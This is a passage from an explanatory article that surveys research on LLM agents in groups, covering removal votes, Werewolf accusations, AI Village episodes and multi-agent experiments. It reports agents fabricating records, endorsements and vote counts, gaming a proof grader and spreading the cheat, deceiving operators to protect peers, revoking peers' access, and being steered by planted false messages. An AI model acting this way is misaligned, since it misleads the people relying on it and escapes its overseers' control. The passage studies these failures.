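These notes gave the voters rules, values or consequences to accept. In a small exploratory test, Rehm instead used false information, looking for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a removal it normally rejected. The ballot described a lake that could feed everyone and warned that the removed agent would not survive for long. Rehm did not allow messages that told the model how to vote. Rehm scored candidate messages on 10 ballots, screened them on another 20, and then tested the chosen message on 40 new ones.

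The chosen message was written as an official correction and made false claims about the community's situation and the agent facing removal. The model approved the removal in 3 of 40 ballots with a neutral message and in 37 of 40 with the false one. Of those 37 ballots, 33 still included ethical concerns.

If the message had been true, the removal would have been much easier to defend. The model mistakenly trusted the message over the ballot's description of the lake, which contradicted it. It had some reason to, because genuine corrections replace earlier information and it had no tool for checking who had sent this one. Its ethical concern did little to prevent the mistake. In the test with added notes, models voiced concern in more than 90% of ballots under every note, whether or not they approved the removal.

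The test involved only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, which was unusually sensitive to added text. The notes about due process and the victim's death lowered its approval of removing a peer by 57 and 43 points, the largest drops among the eight models. The message also came from a search for one that worked. The jump from 3 to 37 therefore shows the effect of a well-chosen falsehood on a susceptible voter, and a rumour that arises by chance in a town would probably have less effect.

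Ordinary peer pressure had a smaller effect, raising approval to at most 70% on the 10 ballots used for scoring during the search. Rehm didn't test it on new ballots, and the best of many candidates scored on so few ballots tends to look more effective than it is. In a separate pilot with four models and 672 ballots, threats, rewards for silence and pressure not to criticize the proposal had no clear effect on approval. Those messages didn't show how other agents had voted, so the pilot provides little evidence about conformity.

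### Discussion and the acceptance of harm

The models in these ballot tests voted alone, but agents in a town can talk before they vote. Discussion can make models more willing to accept harm. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. The models rated how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three copies of the same model.

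For direct harm, groups gave higher ratings. The estimated effect was 0.594 on a logarithmic scale, which means that the odds of a rating above any given point were

e^0.594 ≈ 1.8

times as high in a group as alone. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. All six models shifted, but GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

The cause is less clear. The paper reports that groups became more impartial, showing more equal concern for everyone, but its breakdown by model shows no significant increase for any of the six. Five of them did become more willing to accept harm as a means to an end. The groups also spent six rounds on each dilemma, and longer thought can change a model's answer even without discussion. In Rehm's ballots, extended reasoning raised approval of a removal by 13.7 points under fatal scarcity and lowered it by 2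 points in abundance.

In these dilemmas, the harm saves other people and the agents risk nothing themselves. The results are therefore more relevant to a removal that agents regard as a sacrifice for the town than to one meant to punish a neighbour for theft. The agents in the fishery also talked before they voted and rejected most removals, so discussion does not always lead to removal.

### Accusations in Werewolf

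Hidden-role games combine removal votes with false accusations. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. The werewolves eliminate someone each night, and during the day all players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling every werewolf, so the werewolves gain by accusing innocent players. Two villagers have special roles: the Seer secretly learns another player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect someone.

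Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how an accusation changes a listener's view of the accuser and the accused. They used 1,224 messages, drawn from 200 games, in which one player suspected or accused another. Forty open-weight models, playing villagers, rated both players before the message and then reported how it changed their view. The scales ran from −3 (towards villager) to +3 (towards werewolf).

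A direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused by an average of 0.98 points if a villager made it and 0.74 if a werewolf did. It also made the accuser look more innocent. When the listener already trusted the accuser, suspicion of the accused rose almost equally for villagers' accusations (0.94) and werewolves' (0.96).

This last result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a listener that wrongly trusts a werewolf has little else to go on, and most villagers are only guessing when they accuse someone. Models with at least 30 billion parameters were better at using distrust. When they already suspected a werewolf, its accusations slightly lowered their suspicion of the accused, by 0.12 points. In the same situation, the smallest models' suspicion of the accused rose by 0.30 points.

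*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) measured how often models playing villagers voted for an actual werewolf. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o did so in 77% and 76% of their votes, so nearly a quarter of their votes went to innocent players. Random voting would have picked a werewolf 43% of the time, and the four smallest of the ten models were not reliably better than chance.

GPT-5-mini did worse when it followed a strategy guide it had written. The guide recommended voting for a player to see who would defend them. Villagers using the guide put 48% of their votes on werewolves, down from 68%. Accusing someone as an experiment can mislead the group. This is relevant to the town because Mira's instructions, at least in the first run, included setting up trust tests.

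#### A trusted player who lies

Win rates in these games vary too much to show how easily liars can get innocent agents expelled. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), werewolves won 70 of 100 games and the village won 10. In *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026), the village won about 71% of games when every player pursued its assigned goal. Both studies used four ordinary villagers, a Seer, a Doctor and two werewolves, so the difference must come from the models, the software or the details of the rules.

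Agarwal and colleagues also report that the Seer and the Doctor attracted more suspicion than the werewolves, perhaps because they held back what they knew. However, the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The reported average of 32.4 statements per game would make 3,240 in 100 games, but the breakdown by role covers only 324.

Fauchard and colleagues tested what happens when one player secretly changes sides. When the Seer worked for the werewolves, the village's win rate fell by up to 57 points. Other players can't look up roles themselves, so they can't easily refute a Seer's false report. The change was also hard to detect in public conversation, although it showed clearly in the agents' private reasoning. Each setting had only 30 games, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In a town, an agent that others rely on to read the theft records could do similar damage.

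### How much the rules explain

The village must exile someone to win at Werewolf, so its votes do not show that agents would choose to expel a peer. In some other games, the rules themselves require removals. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran 999 games modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Each game began with seven agents, who voted out one of their number in each of five rounds. The software broke ties at random, so the rules guaranteed 4,995 removals, whatever the agents thought of each other. Murphy warns that behaviour in such a low-stakes game may not carry over to situations with higher stakes.

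*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) uses an Exclusion game, which a group of 9 to 25 agents can win only by shrinking to a few members. In each round, every agent must name a peer to remove, and about two thirds must agree on the same one. No agent has done anything wrong, and there is no correct choice.

The rules force the agents to remove someone but let them choose whom. When agents could see which model family each of them supposedly belonged to, they voted in blocs based on those labels. The blocs still formed when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, but not when the labels were removed. In Emergence's mixed world, visible model names could have influenced who lost a vote, but it is unclear from the press reports whether residents saw any. Hiding the names might not remove all favouritism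 of this kind. Murphy's players had anonymous names, yet in the final vote they were 8.3 points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider.

GovSim-SelfGovern allowed removal but did not require it, and very few removals passed. The contrast suggests that the rules explain much of how often agents vote each other out. Removal was also optional in Emergence's first run. If it was optional in the second run too, the September vote cannot be explained as a move the game required.

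Giving agents an optional power can still encourage them to use it. Rehm's instructions listed membership as one of the things a law could change, which suggested the idea to the agents, and scarcity then gave them a reason to act on it. Agents in Emergence's first run also had a removal procedure and depended on a limited supply of credits.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that, in other settings, models sometimes protect a peer from shutdown, even by deceiving their operators. This need not contradict the removal votes, because the models in those tests were evaluating a peer or managing its files and did not have to compete with it for food or credits. The same model can also behave differently depending on how the decision is presented. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused tasks that would shut down a peer and argued that the peer deserved an appeals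 process. Under Rehm's edited law, it rejected every immediate removal and approved every deferred one when the ballot did not name the victim.

### From these experiments to the September vote

The experiments make several parts of the September scenario plausible. Agents propose removing each other even when they don't need to, they readily believe a trusted accuser, and a false message can turn a firm no into a yes. If records showed agents expressing regret or moral doubt before the vote, that would not be a reason to question the report, because models in these tests often voiced concern and still approved the removal.

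A vote to delete a named neighbour immediately would be more surprising. Such laws rarely passed in the fishery, where a simple majority was enough, and the first run of Emergence World required 70%. If the second run kept that threshold, something probably made the proposal unusually acceptable, perhaps a persuasive falsehood, a real grievance, a delay before the rule took effect, or a model that approves removals easily.

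None of the experiments tested a case where an ordinary neighbour makes a false accusation, others can check it, and the group then holds a binding vote in which it is free to reject the removal. Rehm's false message appeared to come from an official source, and a single model received it and voted alone. Werewolf has false accusations, but ordinary villagers have no records to consult, and the village has to exile someone to win. The experiments therefore don't show whether agents would open the theft records before voting, or whether the result would change their minds. The fishery also lasted only 12 rounds, which is too short for agents to develop the kind of grievance that built up against Mira and Flora over days of theft and arson.

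## Observation of agents working together outside simulated towns

In March 2026, agents in a project called the AI Village voted unanimously to exclude GPT-5 from their team for the rest of the day. One of them claimed to have found a hidden message in GPT-5's code, but there was no such message.

AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the Village as a public experiment. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, email and a lasting memory, and the agents share a group chat. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day. Unlike the residents of Emergence's town, who could affect only the town, these agents write to real people and publish on the web.

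### A vote against an innocent agent

The vote took place while twelve agents were building a role-playing game together. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) reproduces the organisers' rules. Each morning every agent privately rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day, who had to slip references to eggs into the game. If an agent proposed a meeting and three others agreed, the group had five minutes to discuss and vote. The majority decided who left for the day, and a tie removed nobody. All agents revealed their roles at the end of the day and returned the next morning.

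Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 converted the irregular spacing in one of GPT-5's scripts into the letters E and G, which gave EGGEEEGEEGGEEG. The others accepted this as a sign of sabotage. GPT-5 apologised, although it was never a saboteur during the game.

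The pattern was worthless as evidence. There are 16,384 possible strings of 14 letters made up of E and G, and only 1,596 of them do not contain "EGG". If all strings are equally likely, the chance of finding an egg is

1 − 1,596/16,384 ≈ 0.90

so almost any untidy script would have incriminated its author. The other agents could have discovered this by trying the method on their own code, but neither Tekofsky nor Kozobarich mentions anyone doing so. They also had reason to be cautious, because an agent had only a one in six chance of being a saboteur, and on about one day in nine a group of twelve would have no saboteur at all.

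This episode comes close to a case none of the experiments tested, where an ordinary peer makes a false accusation and the other agents can check it before voting and are free to vote no. But the organisers had told the agents to look for saboteurs, and GPT-5 lost only one day's work, rather than its existence. The false pattern may also have mattered less than the existing suspicion. Outside this game, the published accounts of the Village and of the other systems described below contain no binding vote to expel a peer.

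In a second doubtful vote in the same game, the group voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. An organiser confirmed the next day that the failure had been real. Kozobarich reports that the agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand. The exclusion should have expired by then, so letting it stand probably changed little. But one agent recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues", which could count against Claude Code in a later vote.

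A true accusation also failed after Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped messages, but Sonnet insisted that its peers were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some of them could not find the message and began to doubt the records. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. Access to records therefore does not settle a dispute if agents trust a confident denial as much as the log.

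### Invented documents and endorsements

In 2025 four Village agents had to organise an event for 100 people. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. All four agents searched for the contacts for four days, although several humans told them that the list had never existed. They eventually accepted this and gave up.

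According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the false belief spread between agents through shared files, without any messages. But the Village's own account begins with a message from o3, so both channels probably played a part. The error spread even though the group included models from different companies. After months of similar inventions by o3, the operator banned it from the Village for spreading false information, without a vote by the other agents.

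The way the Village stores memories helps explain why corrections had so little effect. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. Repeated summaries can keep a conclusion but drop the doubt attached to it. In AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), an organiser had to explain to the agents that they had not lost any responses to a signup form. The organiser thought that one agent had made the responses up and "then you all recorded it to your memory".

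Kozobarich describes a similar search for a document that didn't exist, in which the agents interpreted the humans' correction as gaslighting. Their logs showed the search, but this wasn't evidence that the document existed. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that praised the group for trusting its collective experience over official statements.

Another false claim reached people outside the group. Agents built a tool to help people find out which benefits they could receive, and offered it to charities. Only Heifer International replied, declining in two separate messages. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Over dozens of emails, this became a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

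Claude Opus 4.1 had received one of the rejections itself and correctly noted it in its memory, next to Sonnet's claim of validation. It still repeated the claim, though it could have caught the error by comparing those two lines in its own notes. The harm was limited because the agents had invented most of the email addresses. The practice ended because the organisers eventually told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, not because an agent noticed the mistake.

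Checking did correct a false claim in a dispute over leadership. The agents held a public vote on whether o3 should remain in charge of a project, and o3 announced made-up results in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked the count and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3, and o3 then gave up the position. Sonnet could read a record that clearly answered the question, and nobody had yet relied on the false result.

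Agents can also confirm an error when they check a claim. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes a case in which Davis commented on Claude Opus 4.5's blog and Opus replied. Sonnet 4.5 searched its own blog by mistake, failed to find the comment and reported that it did not exist. Opus then looked for its reply, misread the page, concluded that it had hallucinated replying and published an article about the supposed hallucination. A reader corrected Opus about an hour after Sonnet's report, and Opus accepted the correction and told the other agents. It would have been better for a second agent to follow a direct link to the comment, since both searches began with a misunderstanding.

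### False identities and warnings

These errors arose without anyone trying to cause them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead invited twenty researchers to probe and mislead a group of agents over two weeks in February 2026. The agents had email, file storage, a chat service and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two, Doug and Mira, on Claude Opus 4.6. (This Mira is unrelated to the one in Emergence World.)

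In one test, a researcher posing as Doug and Mira's owner emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts. Both agents rightly disbelieved the email, but they checked it by asking the owner's chat account, which the email had described as stolen. One agent praised the other's agreement as "good redundancy", but the agreement added little because both relied on the same account, much as all ten voters might rely on one billboard. If the warning had been true, the impostor could have reassured both agents at once.

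On another occasion a researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they read each other's summaries, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to learn how their systems were set up, and Mira promised to refuse such requests in future. Nobody had told them to compare notes. However, Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so the warning may not have had any effect beyond the conversation.

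Whether an agent passed on a false message seems to have depended partly on its apparent sender. One agent refused to broadcast a fake system update after decoding and inspecting it. Another accepted an invented emergency from a researcher posing as its owner and sent an accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list. In a third test, a researcher planted a list of banned members, with reasons for each ban, in a rules document that an agent trusted. The agent removed people from the chat server, including members of the research team. These expulsions were based on planted charges, though a single agent carried them out and the people expelled were human.

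Warnings can become misinformation. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 owed money on a prediction market, and someone broke into its account there. GLM-5.2, an agent whose job was to look after the others' well-being, began to describe requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign. The next day, Opus 4.5 did not recognise a repayment request it had sent and concluded that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 agreed because this fitted the pattern it had been warning about. Opus 4.6 wrote a note to ignore all pressure over the loan and refused to pay.

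In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, an outside reader, floomf2653, reconstructed this from the Village's public recordings in reply to an article the agents had drafted. The timestamps are strong evidence that Opus 4.5 wrote the message. The evidence that the warnings caused Opus 4.6 to refuse payment is weaker, because the break-in had already given it a reason to be suspicious.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers larger numbers but less detail. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found instructions in 18.4% of 39,026 posts, and those posts drew a larger share of warnings than others did. They identified instructions by keywords, including common words such as "do" and "use", so many of the instructions may have been harmless. The data contained only 5,712 comments, so at least 85% of posts had no recorded comment. *MoltNet* (2026) also found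 that agents there object to breaches of a community's norms but usually disengage instead of escalating a conflict. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, analysed 1.3 million posts and concluded that real social life "largely fails to emerge" on the site. Objections on Moltbook are therefore weak evidence that a community of agents would stop a dangerous rumour.

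### A practice that paid

Google DeepMind had a group of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, prove 71 mathematical statements in a form that software could check, according to Clark's summary of the company's paper in *Import AI 472*. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that the grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it.

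In the first 57 minutes, the group correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a way to fool the grader. The method spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. The average pace rose from one problem every 92 seconds to one every 48 seconds. The set included conjectures that nobody had ever proved, but someone watching only the score could have mistaken this for a good run.

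Nine per cent of the agents used the trick without hesitation, and another 5% were reluctant at first but then joined in. Each problem closed once an agent had submitted an accepted solution, so agents who cheated could, with far less effort, close problems that honest agents were still working on. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one agent's conclusion that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The agent was right about that run, since nobody was enforcing the rule.

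The agents were therefore spreading a practice that earned them credit. Those that adopted it could see that the proofs were not genuine, so the kind of correction that worked against false articles in the laboratory would have given them no new information. Taking credit away from false proofs would have addressed the cause more directly. The library falsely implied that the problems had been solved, which could mislead agents looking for sound techniques.

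Twenty-four percent of the agents checked and objected. One confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, warned the others on the public board and reported it to the organisers. Nobody read the reports during the run, and the agents could not dispute a proof or remove it from the library. The cheating ended when there were no problems left. Another 62% of the agents never noticed it. Even if the group could have expelled cheats under the 70% rule of Emergence's first run, the 24 objectors would have needed 46 of those 62 agents to join them in less than half an hour.

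The Next Web reports similar behaviour in independent runs, so a freak event is unlikely. It also argues that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. That is plausible for the first cheat, which needed no help, but other agents learned the method through the library. Only a comparison with a group that had no library could show whether its benefits outweighed that harm.

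### Agents that review each other's work

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 found by agents working independently.

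The comparison favours the group, which used 27 million tokens (the units in which models read and write text) against 6.5 million for the independent agents. About half of the group's findings came from parts of the code where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the parts that both searched, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. The group also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. The experiment shows that a group with peer review can produce many accepted findings. It does not show how many errors the review removed, because Anthropic gives no count of the false reports that review rejected and did not run the same group without review.

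The Village's game gives a rough idea of how much review can catch. Agents required two reviewers for each change to the code and scanned it for forbidden words. AI Digest's summary, which a language model wrote, describes 11 hidden references, or "eggs", of which reviewers caught nine. The summary emphasises that only two eggs got through more than 300 changes, but that figure is less informative because most of the changes contained no egg. The two that got through were a phoenix, which was not on the list of forbidden words, and an egg drawn as a shape without words. The reviewers, who also voted out an innocent colleague, were fairly good at finding real sabotage when they checked the code for something specific.

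Trying to reproduce a result is a stronger check than reading it. In an earlier Village project, agents found that they could not reproduce 48% of the software bugs they had reported, according to another machine-written summary from AI Digest.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had a fresh agent review every result their groups of agents produced. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked themselves, but estimate that checking everything would take months. They also had no comparison group without reviewers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a reviewer usually comes from the same model family as the author, so both can have the same blind spots. A fresh reviewer does not inherit the author's mistaken memories, though, so one would have helped in the search for the mailing list.

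Review also depends on whether the group listens to a member who knows something the others don't. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, with the facts divided much as in Stasser and Titus's student experiment. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. So even if nobody lied, an agent with proof of a colleague's innocence could fail to save that colleague in most of these groups.

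### What observation can establish

Observing agents in the field reveals failures that an experimenter might not think to test for. Nobody designed the egg in GPT-5's indentation or the empty file that lent support to an imaginary mailing list. The agents also used real email accounts and real code, which removes one of the main doubts about simulated towns. Because the Village publishes its recordings, an outsider could challenge the agents' version of the loan dispute.

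These cases do not show how common such failures are, because observers write about the episodes that strike them, and quiet successes leave little to write about. Shapira and colleagues likewise set out to show that failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. The Village's team says in *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* that it has more data than it can process. The team also finds it hard to predict when agents will resist a peer. It names DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5's accuser, as the model with the highest detected rate of duping others, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 has refused to go along with a performance measure that DeepSeek made up. To learn how reliable the game's votes were, someone would have to check every accusation against the dice.

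In repeated trials with real tools, Anthropic asked three agents running on the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Agents on every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. In many runs, one agent removed its peers without a vote by revoking their access to the machine, which ended the dispute.

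Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Agents often made peace after they realised that their peers had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Telling half of the groups about the conflicting instructions at the start would show whether correcting the false belief that peers are hostile is enough to stop agents from locking each other out.
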